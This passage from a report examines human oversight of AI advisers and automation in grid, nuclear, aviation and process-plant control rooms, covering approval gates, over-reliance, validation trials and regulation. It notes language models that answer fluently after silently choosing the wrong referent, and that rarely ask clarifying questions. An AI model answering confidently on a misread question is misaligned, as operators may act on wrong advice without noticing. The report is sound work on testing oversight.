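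In three runs the model proposed disconnecting one line when the task called for two. The gate correctly held these proposals for approval, but a test script played the operator and approved whatever the model proposed. The benchmark therefore shows that the system does not act without approval, but not whether a person would read the proposal before approving it. The log records who approved what and when, but not whether that person understood it. Mylonas and colleagues plan a simulation with operators that will measure, among other things, whether the operators notice answers drawn from the wrong data.

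*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, by Picault and Goubet (2026) at RTE, describes an assistant for grid studies, a less urgent job in which analysts test whether a network could withstand outages and other changes. The assistant has 34 tools for loading a simulated network, altering it, calculating power flows and testing outages. In the planned workflow, the model proposes a plan, the analyst approves it, and the assistant asks for approval again before each new round of work. It can also export a script so that others can repeat the study. The assistant has completed a multi-step outage analysis in early tests, but studies with users are still to come.

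*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a nuclear prototype designed to take account of the operator as well as the plant. One program matches written procedures to the screens and buttons used to carry them out. A "cognitive twin" simulates how an operator would search the screen, remember and act, to predict delays and confusion. A language model estimates the chance of human error. A "safety gate" then combines these predictions. The system may help the operator navigate the screens when the risk is low, but when the risk is high it may only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for approval.

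One problem with this design is that the gate requires an extra decision just when it predicts that the operator is overloaded. The error estimate is also slow. It can take up to 150 seconds, and about 25 alarms would arrive in that time at the rate of the last 75 minutes before the Toledo fire. Because the twin simulates a typical operator, it can identify a step that needs 11 interactions in a row as error-prone, but it can't detect whether the person at the desk has made the error.

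Xiao and colleagues collected data from graduate students who carried out shutdown procedures on a reactor simulator. The paper gives the number of students as three in one place and six in another. It reports about 3 hours of data from sessions of at most 40 minutes, which fits six students better. The twin's predicted times closely matched the students' times. But the paper does not compare people working with and without the system, so it provides no evidence that the system would help an operator.

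### Fluent conversation without common ground

A fitting reply is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a person, because a model can write one even when it has misread the question. If an operator asks, "Will the northern line cope this afternoon?", a colleague who knows that two lines match that description would ask which one, but a model may pick one and answer fluently.

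Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and others in which language models wrote turns in existing dialogues. The models used fewer *grounding acts*, such as clarifying questions and acknowledgements, than people did, and seemed to write as if common ground already existed. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Lindley and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which models failed to ask for clarification, or cleared up ambiguous wording but missed a deeper disagreement about the task.

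Designers can partly compensate for this without changing the model. The Greek assistant prints the data source and settings under each answer, so the operator can spot "solar" where it should be "wind". Its developers also plan a fixed list of easily confused sources that would trigger a clarifying question before the model retrieves anything. The list would cover only confusions someone has already thought of, but it would trigger the question every time one of those came up.

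An AI assistant's questions can also reveal disagreements between people. Lindley and colleagues studied a scientific team whose AI agent asked structured questions, one at a time, before writing any code. Three members each gave a different answer to one question. If a control-room crew asked an assistant to prepare for a shutdown, its questions might reveal that the crew members had different plans.

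### Records that outlive their meaning

An AI agent that works with several shifts depends on written records such as goals, plans, logs and notes about equipment. Lindley and colleagues use the term *coordination continuity* for how well people and agents keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes. They describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding, acts on it, drifts apart as circumstances change, and has to rebuild it. Stored records can hide the drift because their wording stays the same even when its significance has changed.

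They observed this in their own work. Their team kept its goals and specifications in a shared repository, which its agents consulted first. The team's thinking changed in meetings and conversations, but the team often didn't update the files. The repository also held 186 meeting transcripts, which made it hard to tell what an agent was taking into account. More context would not necessarily have helped, as the paper cites a study in which giving agents context files raised costs without generally improving their success.

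In a control room, the record might be a note saying that a storage tank is under repair. If nobody removes the note after the repair, the controller will keep sending liquid to the other tank, which is harmless until that tank is full. A note saying that a tank is available would be more dangerous if it were still there after the tank went back into maintenance. Even a record that nobody needs to edit can change in meaning, as the level gauge readings at Toledo did after the overhaul.

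Lindley and colleagues recommend checking records at "consequential moments", when an action depends on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. At a shift handover, for example, the assistant could list the notes it is relying on, with their dates, and ask the incoming operator to confirm the ones that no sensor can check. If it asked about every note, operators would soon confirm them without thinking.

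The evidence for this framework comes from two small teams and the researchers' own group, all doing office work, and nobody has yet tested it in advance on a new case. Control rooms have stricter procedures for logs and handovers, and they have instruments that can show when a note is outdated. But instruments often don't monitor temporary repairs and workarounds, and the problem is most likely to appear there.

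### Operators' own views

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators about changes in their work. The operators regarded automation as essential in a grid that increasingly needs active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need, and past experience with outdated systems and too many tools had made them hesitant.

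The survey covered automation in general, not AI advisers, and 15 people are too few for precise figures. If 12 of them had agreed with a statement, the share among all such operators could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%, even if the sample were random. The complaint about too many tools is still useful to designers, because an adviser on its own screen is one more tool to watch. Mylonas and colleagues estimate that a single question to their assistant replaces five to eight steps on a dashboard. That would help if checking the answer takes fewer steps than the question saves.

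### Familiar faults, unfamiliar faults and long use

The case for advisers is strongest in tasks that people are known to struggle with. A program can process hundreds of alarms without tiring and group those with a common cause. At Toledo, one might have drawn attention to the repeating alarm whose label nearly identified the source of the liquid. Advisers may also speed up diagnosis. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students used a program that identified the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%.

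An adviser can also miss hazards that its designers missed. The Toledo refinery had not effectively recorded that naphtha could enter the fuel gas drum through the tower, so an adviser that learned from the refinery's documents might have missed this hazard too.

Over-reliance matters most in such cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators accept 95% of correct advice and reject only 30% of wrong advice. Suppose also that they solve the fault whenever they reject wrong advice, and fail whenever they reject correct advice:

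familiar fault: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 89% solved

unfamiliar fault: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 43% solved

| | Familiar fault | Unfamiliar fault | All faults, if 5% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 90% | 20% | 87% |
| Operator alone solves it | 80% | 60% | 79% |
| Operator with adviser solves it | 89% | 43% | 86% |

The adviser improves the overall result by seven points, but operators handle unfamiliar faults considerably worse with it. To do as well on those faults as they would alone, they would have to reject just over half of the wrong advice. A trial that used only well-understood faults would not reveal this problem.

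Short trials can also miss what happens as people get used to an adviser. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, over half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose operators diagnose 70% of faults correctly without an adviser, 80% the first time they use one, 74% after a year of using it, and 65% if it becomes unavailable after that year:

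immediate effect: 80 − 70 = +10 points

habituation effect: 74 − 80 = −6 points

overall effect after a year: 74 − 70 = +4 points

skilling effect: 65 − 70 = −5 points

Habituation can also be positive, if operators learn when the adviser tends to be wrong. The skilling effect measures the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared. Sessions of 15 to 18 minutes, like those in the formaldehyde plant study, are too short to show much beyond the immediate effect.

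Wang and Baiocchi recommend a trial in which some people always have the AI's advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. Plants that regularly train their crews in simulators could run such a trial over a year or two. They would need to include unfamiliar faults and deliberately wrong advice, and tell the crews afterwards which advice was wrong.

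## Evidence that regulators require before a system enters service

Before a new nuclear control room in the United States enters service, its designers usually have to show that licensed crews can run the plant from it. NUREG-0711, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission last revised in 2012, guides the agency's reviewers in assessing this, though applicants can propose other methods. The document is unusually specific about how to find out whether operators can work with the information a machine shows them.

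### From a list of tasks to a finished control room

The main steps can be illustrated with a relief valve that may stick open:

1. *Function allocation*: the applicant lists the functions that keep the plant safe and assigns each to people, automation or both. Here automation opens the relief valve, and an operator closes a backup valve if it sticks.
2. *Task analysis*: the applicant works out which alarms, readings and controls each task requires. The operator needs the relief valve's measured position and a control for the backup.
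3. *Design*: designers turn these requirements into screens and controls, and write the procedures and training to go with them.
4. *Task support verification*: the applicant compares the finished interface with the task analysis. A missing valve position counts as a discrepancy, and so does a display that no task needs.
5. *Design verification*: the applicant checks each display and control against human factors guidelines. Partial compliance counts as a discrepancy.
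6. *Validation*: crews operate the complete design.

For the fifth step, applicants can use their own style guide or NUREG-0700, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026). NUREG-0700 covers alarms, on-screen controls, computerised procedures and displays of automation, and the January 2026 edition adds a section on how these work together.

Verification depends on a correct task analysis. If the analysis for Three Mile Island had required the display to show only the command sent to the relief valve, not the valve's actual position, the misleading lamp would have passed verification.

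### Trials with licensed crews

In an integrated system validation, crews run the whole design, including its software and procedures, usually in a full-scope simulator. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) set out the method for the NRC in *Integrated System Validation*.

The scenarios have to include ordinary operation, accidents, failed displays and sudden jumps in workload. Some should deliberately provoke errors, to show whether crews recover. Applicants may not fill the list with textbook accidents that fit the procedures. One of the NRC's examples of a harder case is a burst steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. The tube leaks radioactive water into the steam side of the plant, and operators normally recognise the leak by its radiation. Without the monitors, they have only slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes.

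Several rules make it harder for an applicant to steer the result:

- Nobody on the validation team may have worked on the design.
- The participants must be representative operators. The applicant may not use people from earlier evaluations or pick its best crews.
- Crews train until their performance stops improving, but they do not practise the test scenarios.
- The test plan sets a criterion for each measure and states whether it is pass/fail or diagnostic.

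Suppose calculations show that a crew has 10 minutes to close the backup valve. Whether they close it in time is a pass/fail measure. The number of screens they open while looking for the cause is a diagnostic measure because it helps explain a slow response. The applicant also has to measure workload and situation awareness, which could show that a crew closed the valve in time but wrongly thought a pipe had burst. If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the NRC accepts the design.

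### What clean runs can rule out

Suppose every trial succeeds. If crews would fail a fraction p of such trials, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the trials are independent. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If crews complete 30 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on their failure rate is about 3/30, or 10%. Showing that they fail less than 1% of the time would take about 300 runs without a failure.

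Four crews that each complete 12 scenarios produce 48 runs, which suggests a bound of about 6%. But a crew that misunderstands a display may do so in every scenario that uses it, so the 48 runs are not independent. Only four crews have faced any particular scenario, and the exact bound for four clean runs is much weaker:

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Small trials are still good at finding faults that trip up many crews:

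| Share of crews that would fail a scenario | Chance that 4 crews all pass | Chance that 10 crews all pass | Chance that 30 crews all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 20% | 41% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 21% |
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 74% |

In the 747 experiment with the VNAV ALT label, 16 of 20 pilots failed to correct the mode in time. If 80% of all pilots would fail, fewer than two in a thousand trials with four pilots each would miss the problem. However, the trial would have to include that situation, because adding crews cannot reveal a fault that appears only in a plant state the scenarios leave out.

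Response times are more informative than pass results. Suppose four crews close the backup valve after 5, 6, 6 and 7 minutes. If times follow a bell curve, the chance that the next crew takes more than 10 minutes is about 1%. Crews that took 8, 9, 9 and 10 minutes would also pass, but the chance for the next crew would be about 18%. The NRC tells applicants to allow a margin of error because real performance may vary more than performance in the trials. The bell curve is least reliable for the crews that matter most, because a crew that wrongly believes the valve is closed may never act.

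The simulator also leaves out some of the pressures of real work. The NRC gives the example of the conflict between safety and production, which is missing when shutting down costs nothing.

### What other sectors require

Outside the nuclear industry, rules are less demanding about the operator's understanding:

| Sector | What the applicant or manufacturer must show | Evidence about what the operator understands |
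|---|---|---|
| Nuclear control rooms | Crews can run the plant safely in trials | Measured during the trials |
| Airliners | Trained crews can do their tasks and manage foreseeable errors | Evaluations agreed with the regulator |
| Cars with automated lane keeping | The car can tell whether the driver is available, and can stop if nobody responds | No direct test |
| Cars with partial driving automation | The car detects a disengaged driver, and the design limits mode confusion | Mainly the manufacturer's own evidence |
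| Process plants | The operator has enough time and information to respond to an alarm | Usually inferred from those conditions |

In the US, airliners must meet 14 CFR 25.1302, which took effect in 2013. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and crews must be able to intervene. Where practicable, the equipment must help crews manage errors that designers can reasonably expect, excluding errors of manual flying skill. The rule does not specify how many crews must test the equipment or what result counts as a pass.

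A trial with pilots can mislead if it uses the wrong scenario. Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots responded when the 737 MAX's tail moved without their command. The NTSB found that these tests left out the alerts that a faulty angle-of-attack sensor would also set off, so the test pilots faced a much easier problem than the Lion Air crew did.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to give the Federal Aviation Administration details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. It also required airliners certified after December 2022 to have a system that helps crews prioritise alerts, but later exempted the remaining 737 MAX versions in return for other safety improvements. Full disclosure would have made MCAS harder for reviewers to overlook, but showing that pilots could handle its failure would still have required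 a realistic trial.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation. It took effect in 2021, and amendments have since raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The car must detect at least two signs of an available driver within 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. A driver who is reading also blinks, so these signs are better evidence that the driver is awake than that the driver could take over safely. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the car normally waits at least 10 seconds before it begins slowing to a stop. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, however, viewers' judgements of other cars' speeds were still improving after 20 seconds.

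UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers partial driving automation. The car must warn a driver who looks away for 5 seconds, and the manufacturer must monitor the system's safety after sale. Amendments in 2025 extended the regulation to manoeuvres that the car starts by itself on motorways. The United States does not apply the regulation, and carmakers there certify their own cars.

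Consumer programmes fill part of the gap by rating how well cars monitor their drivers. Euro NCAP's tests distinguish between drivers who turn their heads and those who move only their eyes, which is harder to detect. In March 2024, the IIHS published its first ratings of safeguards for partial automation and rated 11 of 14 systems poor. These tests are useful for comparing monitors, and they address some of the weaknesses the NTSB criticised in BlueCruise. But a car could earn top marks even if its driver wrongly believed it would stop for a stationary vehicle.

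### Credit for an operator's response

In process plants, engineers calculate how much each safeguard reduces the risk of an accident. The main standard for this work is IEC 61511. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) explains that such standards require the design, analysis and validation of safety systems to include the operator's role. An operator can start an accident, provide a separate layer of protection against one, or form part of an automatic safety function.

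By convention, analysts assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm no more than one time in ten, if the alarm is clear and independent of the original fault and there is enough time to act. Suppose a drum starts to overfill once every ten years:

with the usual credit: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overflows a year, or one in 100 years

if operators miss half of the alarms: 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, or one in 20 years

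Supporting the usual credit with trials alone would take about 30 trials without a failure. Analysts normally rely on the conditions instead, and an alarm flood can undermine them. Johnsen and Park (2025) observe in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* that people can need 10 minutes to notice a critical situation, understand it and act correctly. At Toledo, seven minutes passed after the drum's first high-level alarm before the outside operators even got a radio call.

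Like the calculation for the Cambrian line, this one assumes that the safeguard is independent of whatever started the accident. An operator who wrongly believes that opening a valve was safe, as one at Toledo presumably did, is less likely to connect a later alarm with the valve. The same belief can both cause the overflow and delay the response.

### The European Union's oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this work must be able to:

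- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

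Annex III of the Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that only suggests cheaper ways to run a power grid would probably fall outside this definition. Aircraft, cars, trains and marine equipment mostly come under the laws of their own sectors.

The oversight duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products already covered by their own EU safety laws (Loyens & Loeff, *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*). The delay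 is meant to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards.

Those standards will matter a great deal because Article 14 sets no pass mark for oversight and does not explicitly require a trial with the people who will oversee the system. Another article requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics they define beforehand. A standard could apply that requirement to the overseers as well as the software, for example by specifying the share of wrong recommendations that trained operators must reject.

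American authorities have so far relied on voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes. The agencies recommend testing AI before using it, keeping people responsible for safety decisions, and making sure the plant can fall back to a safe state if the AI fails. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance does not specify how to test whether an operator can catch the AI's mistakes.

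### Prescriptive and performance-based rules

A *prescriptive* rule requires a specific feature, such as an indicator of a valve's actual position, while a *performance-based* rule requires a result, such as closing the backup valve in time, and lets the applicant choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive rules are easy to check and can preserve the lessons of past accidents, but they may be a poor fit for new designs. Performance-based rules adapt better, provided that someone measures the performance.

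Part 53, the NRC's newest framework for licensing reactors, which the agency issued in March 2026, mixes the two. The current text, eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, still requires direct indication of whether relief and safety valves are open or closed. It also requires "state-of-the-art human factors engineering principles", an analysis of who or what performs each safety function, and a staffing plan. It does not mention a validation trial.

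Whether a trial takes place may depend on the NRC's reviewers. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets them concentrate on the riskiest parts of a design and skip others. If an applicant did no human factors work on something a reviewer considers important, the reviewer can apply design guidelines or, "if necessary", request a performance-based validation.

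The case for this flexibility is strongest for small reactors that stay safe without anyone's help. The NRC wrote NUREG-0711 for large water-cooled reactors, and a full set of trials would be excessive for a plant whose operators can do little more than shut it down. The flexibility also has commercial appeal, since NRC officials expect the new framework to cut reviews to 18 months or less and possibly halve the cost of applications (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that applicants can propose their own operator staffing based on analyses, which earlier rules allowed only with an exemption.

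The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society wants the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to keep its existing human factors rules and guidelines as a minimum. One reason for caution is that an analysis can overlook the operator's role. According to the NRC's own guidance, some risk analyses record a pump failure when the real cause would be that nobody started the pump. Safety systems that work by natural circulation still need people to inspect and maintain them. Reviewers must therefore check the justification for any claim that a plant has no important human actions.

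Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors specialists at the NRC, defend the graded approach in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*. They argue that it directs attention to novel staffing, remote operation and high levels of automation, where people's contributions to safety matter most. They also call verification and validation "cornerstones" of their discipline. This is a good defense if reviewers do ask for trials of designs with these features, but it will take several completed reviews to show whether they do.

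Reviewers have limited evidence to use in place of a trial. In *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that much of the NRC's guidance is based on research from aviation and defence. Control-room crews are expensive to study, so the researchers trained university students to do simplified versions of the crews' tasks. Studies of students can show how hard it is to spot a changing reading, but students lack the knowledge to diagnose an unfamiliar fault.

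Later simulator studies also show why reviewers can't assume that automation makes an operator's job easier. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues compared management by consent with management by exception, in which automation acts unless the operator stops it. Management by exception gives automation more authority, but it increased workload in some scenarios, particularly on simpler tasks. It sped up responses in some cases, but not on every kind of task.

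### Human oversight without a test

Safety cases often count a person as a safeguard without testing whether that person could do the job. The Cambrian line's designers relied on signallers to check a display that could freeze, and Toledo's hazard studies relied on an operator who turned out to be facing more alarms than they could handle. Adding a human overseer to an AI system can create the same problem if the system acts too fast or gives too little explanation for the overseer to catch its errors.

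Johnsen and Park argue that "human oversight" is too weak a goal and prefer *meaningful human control*, which requires the technology, staffing and organisation to keep people capable of preventing accidents. This rightly puts more of the burden on designers and employers. But Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note that the term has no universally accepted definition and that people disagree about how to apply it. Replacing "oversight" with "meaningful control" in a regulation would achieve little unless the regulation also stated how to measure such control.

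Companies commonly object to the cost of human factors work. Johnsen and Park answer that accidents such as the 737 MAX crashes cost far more, but their comparison leaves out the many projects that skimped on this work and never had an accident. They offer more useful evidence on regulation, citing a 2015 study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that found legal requirements had a permanent effect on companies' willingness to consider human factors.

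Testing operators' responses to every safeguard alarm would be impractical. At 30 trials per alarm and 20 minutes per trial, a plant with 1,000 such alarms would need 10,000 hours in the simulator. Regulators could instead require trials of the few responses on which the safety case depends most, under the conditions in which operators would have to make them. For Toledo, that would have meant sounding the drum's high-level alarm during a flood of other alarms.

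Plants could also collect this evidence during regular training. If six crews each faced one of these alarms unannounced once a year, they would produce 30 trials in five years. The trials would not be fully independent, because the crews would learn from them, but the training would make the safeguard more reliable.
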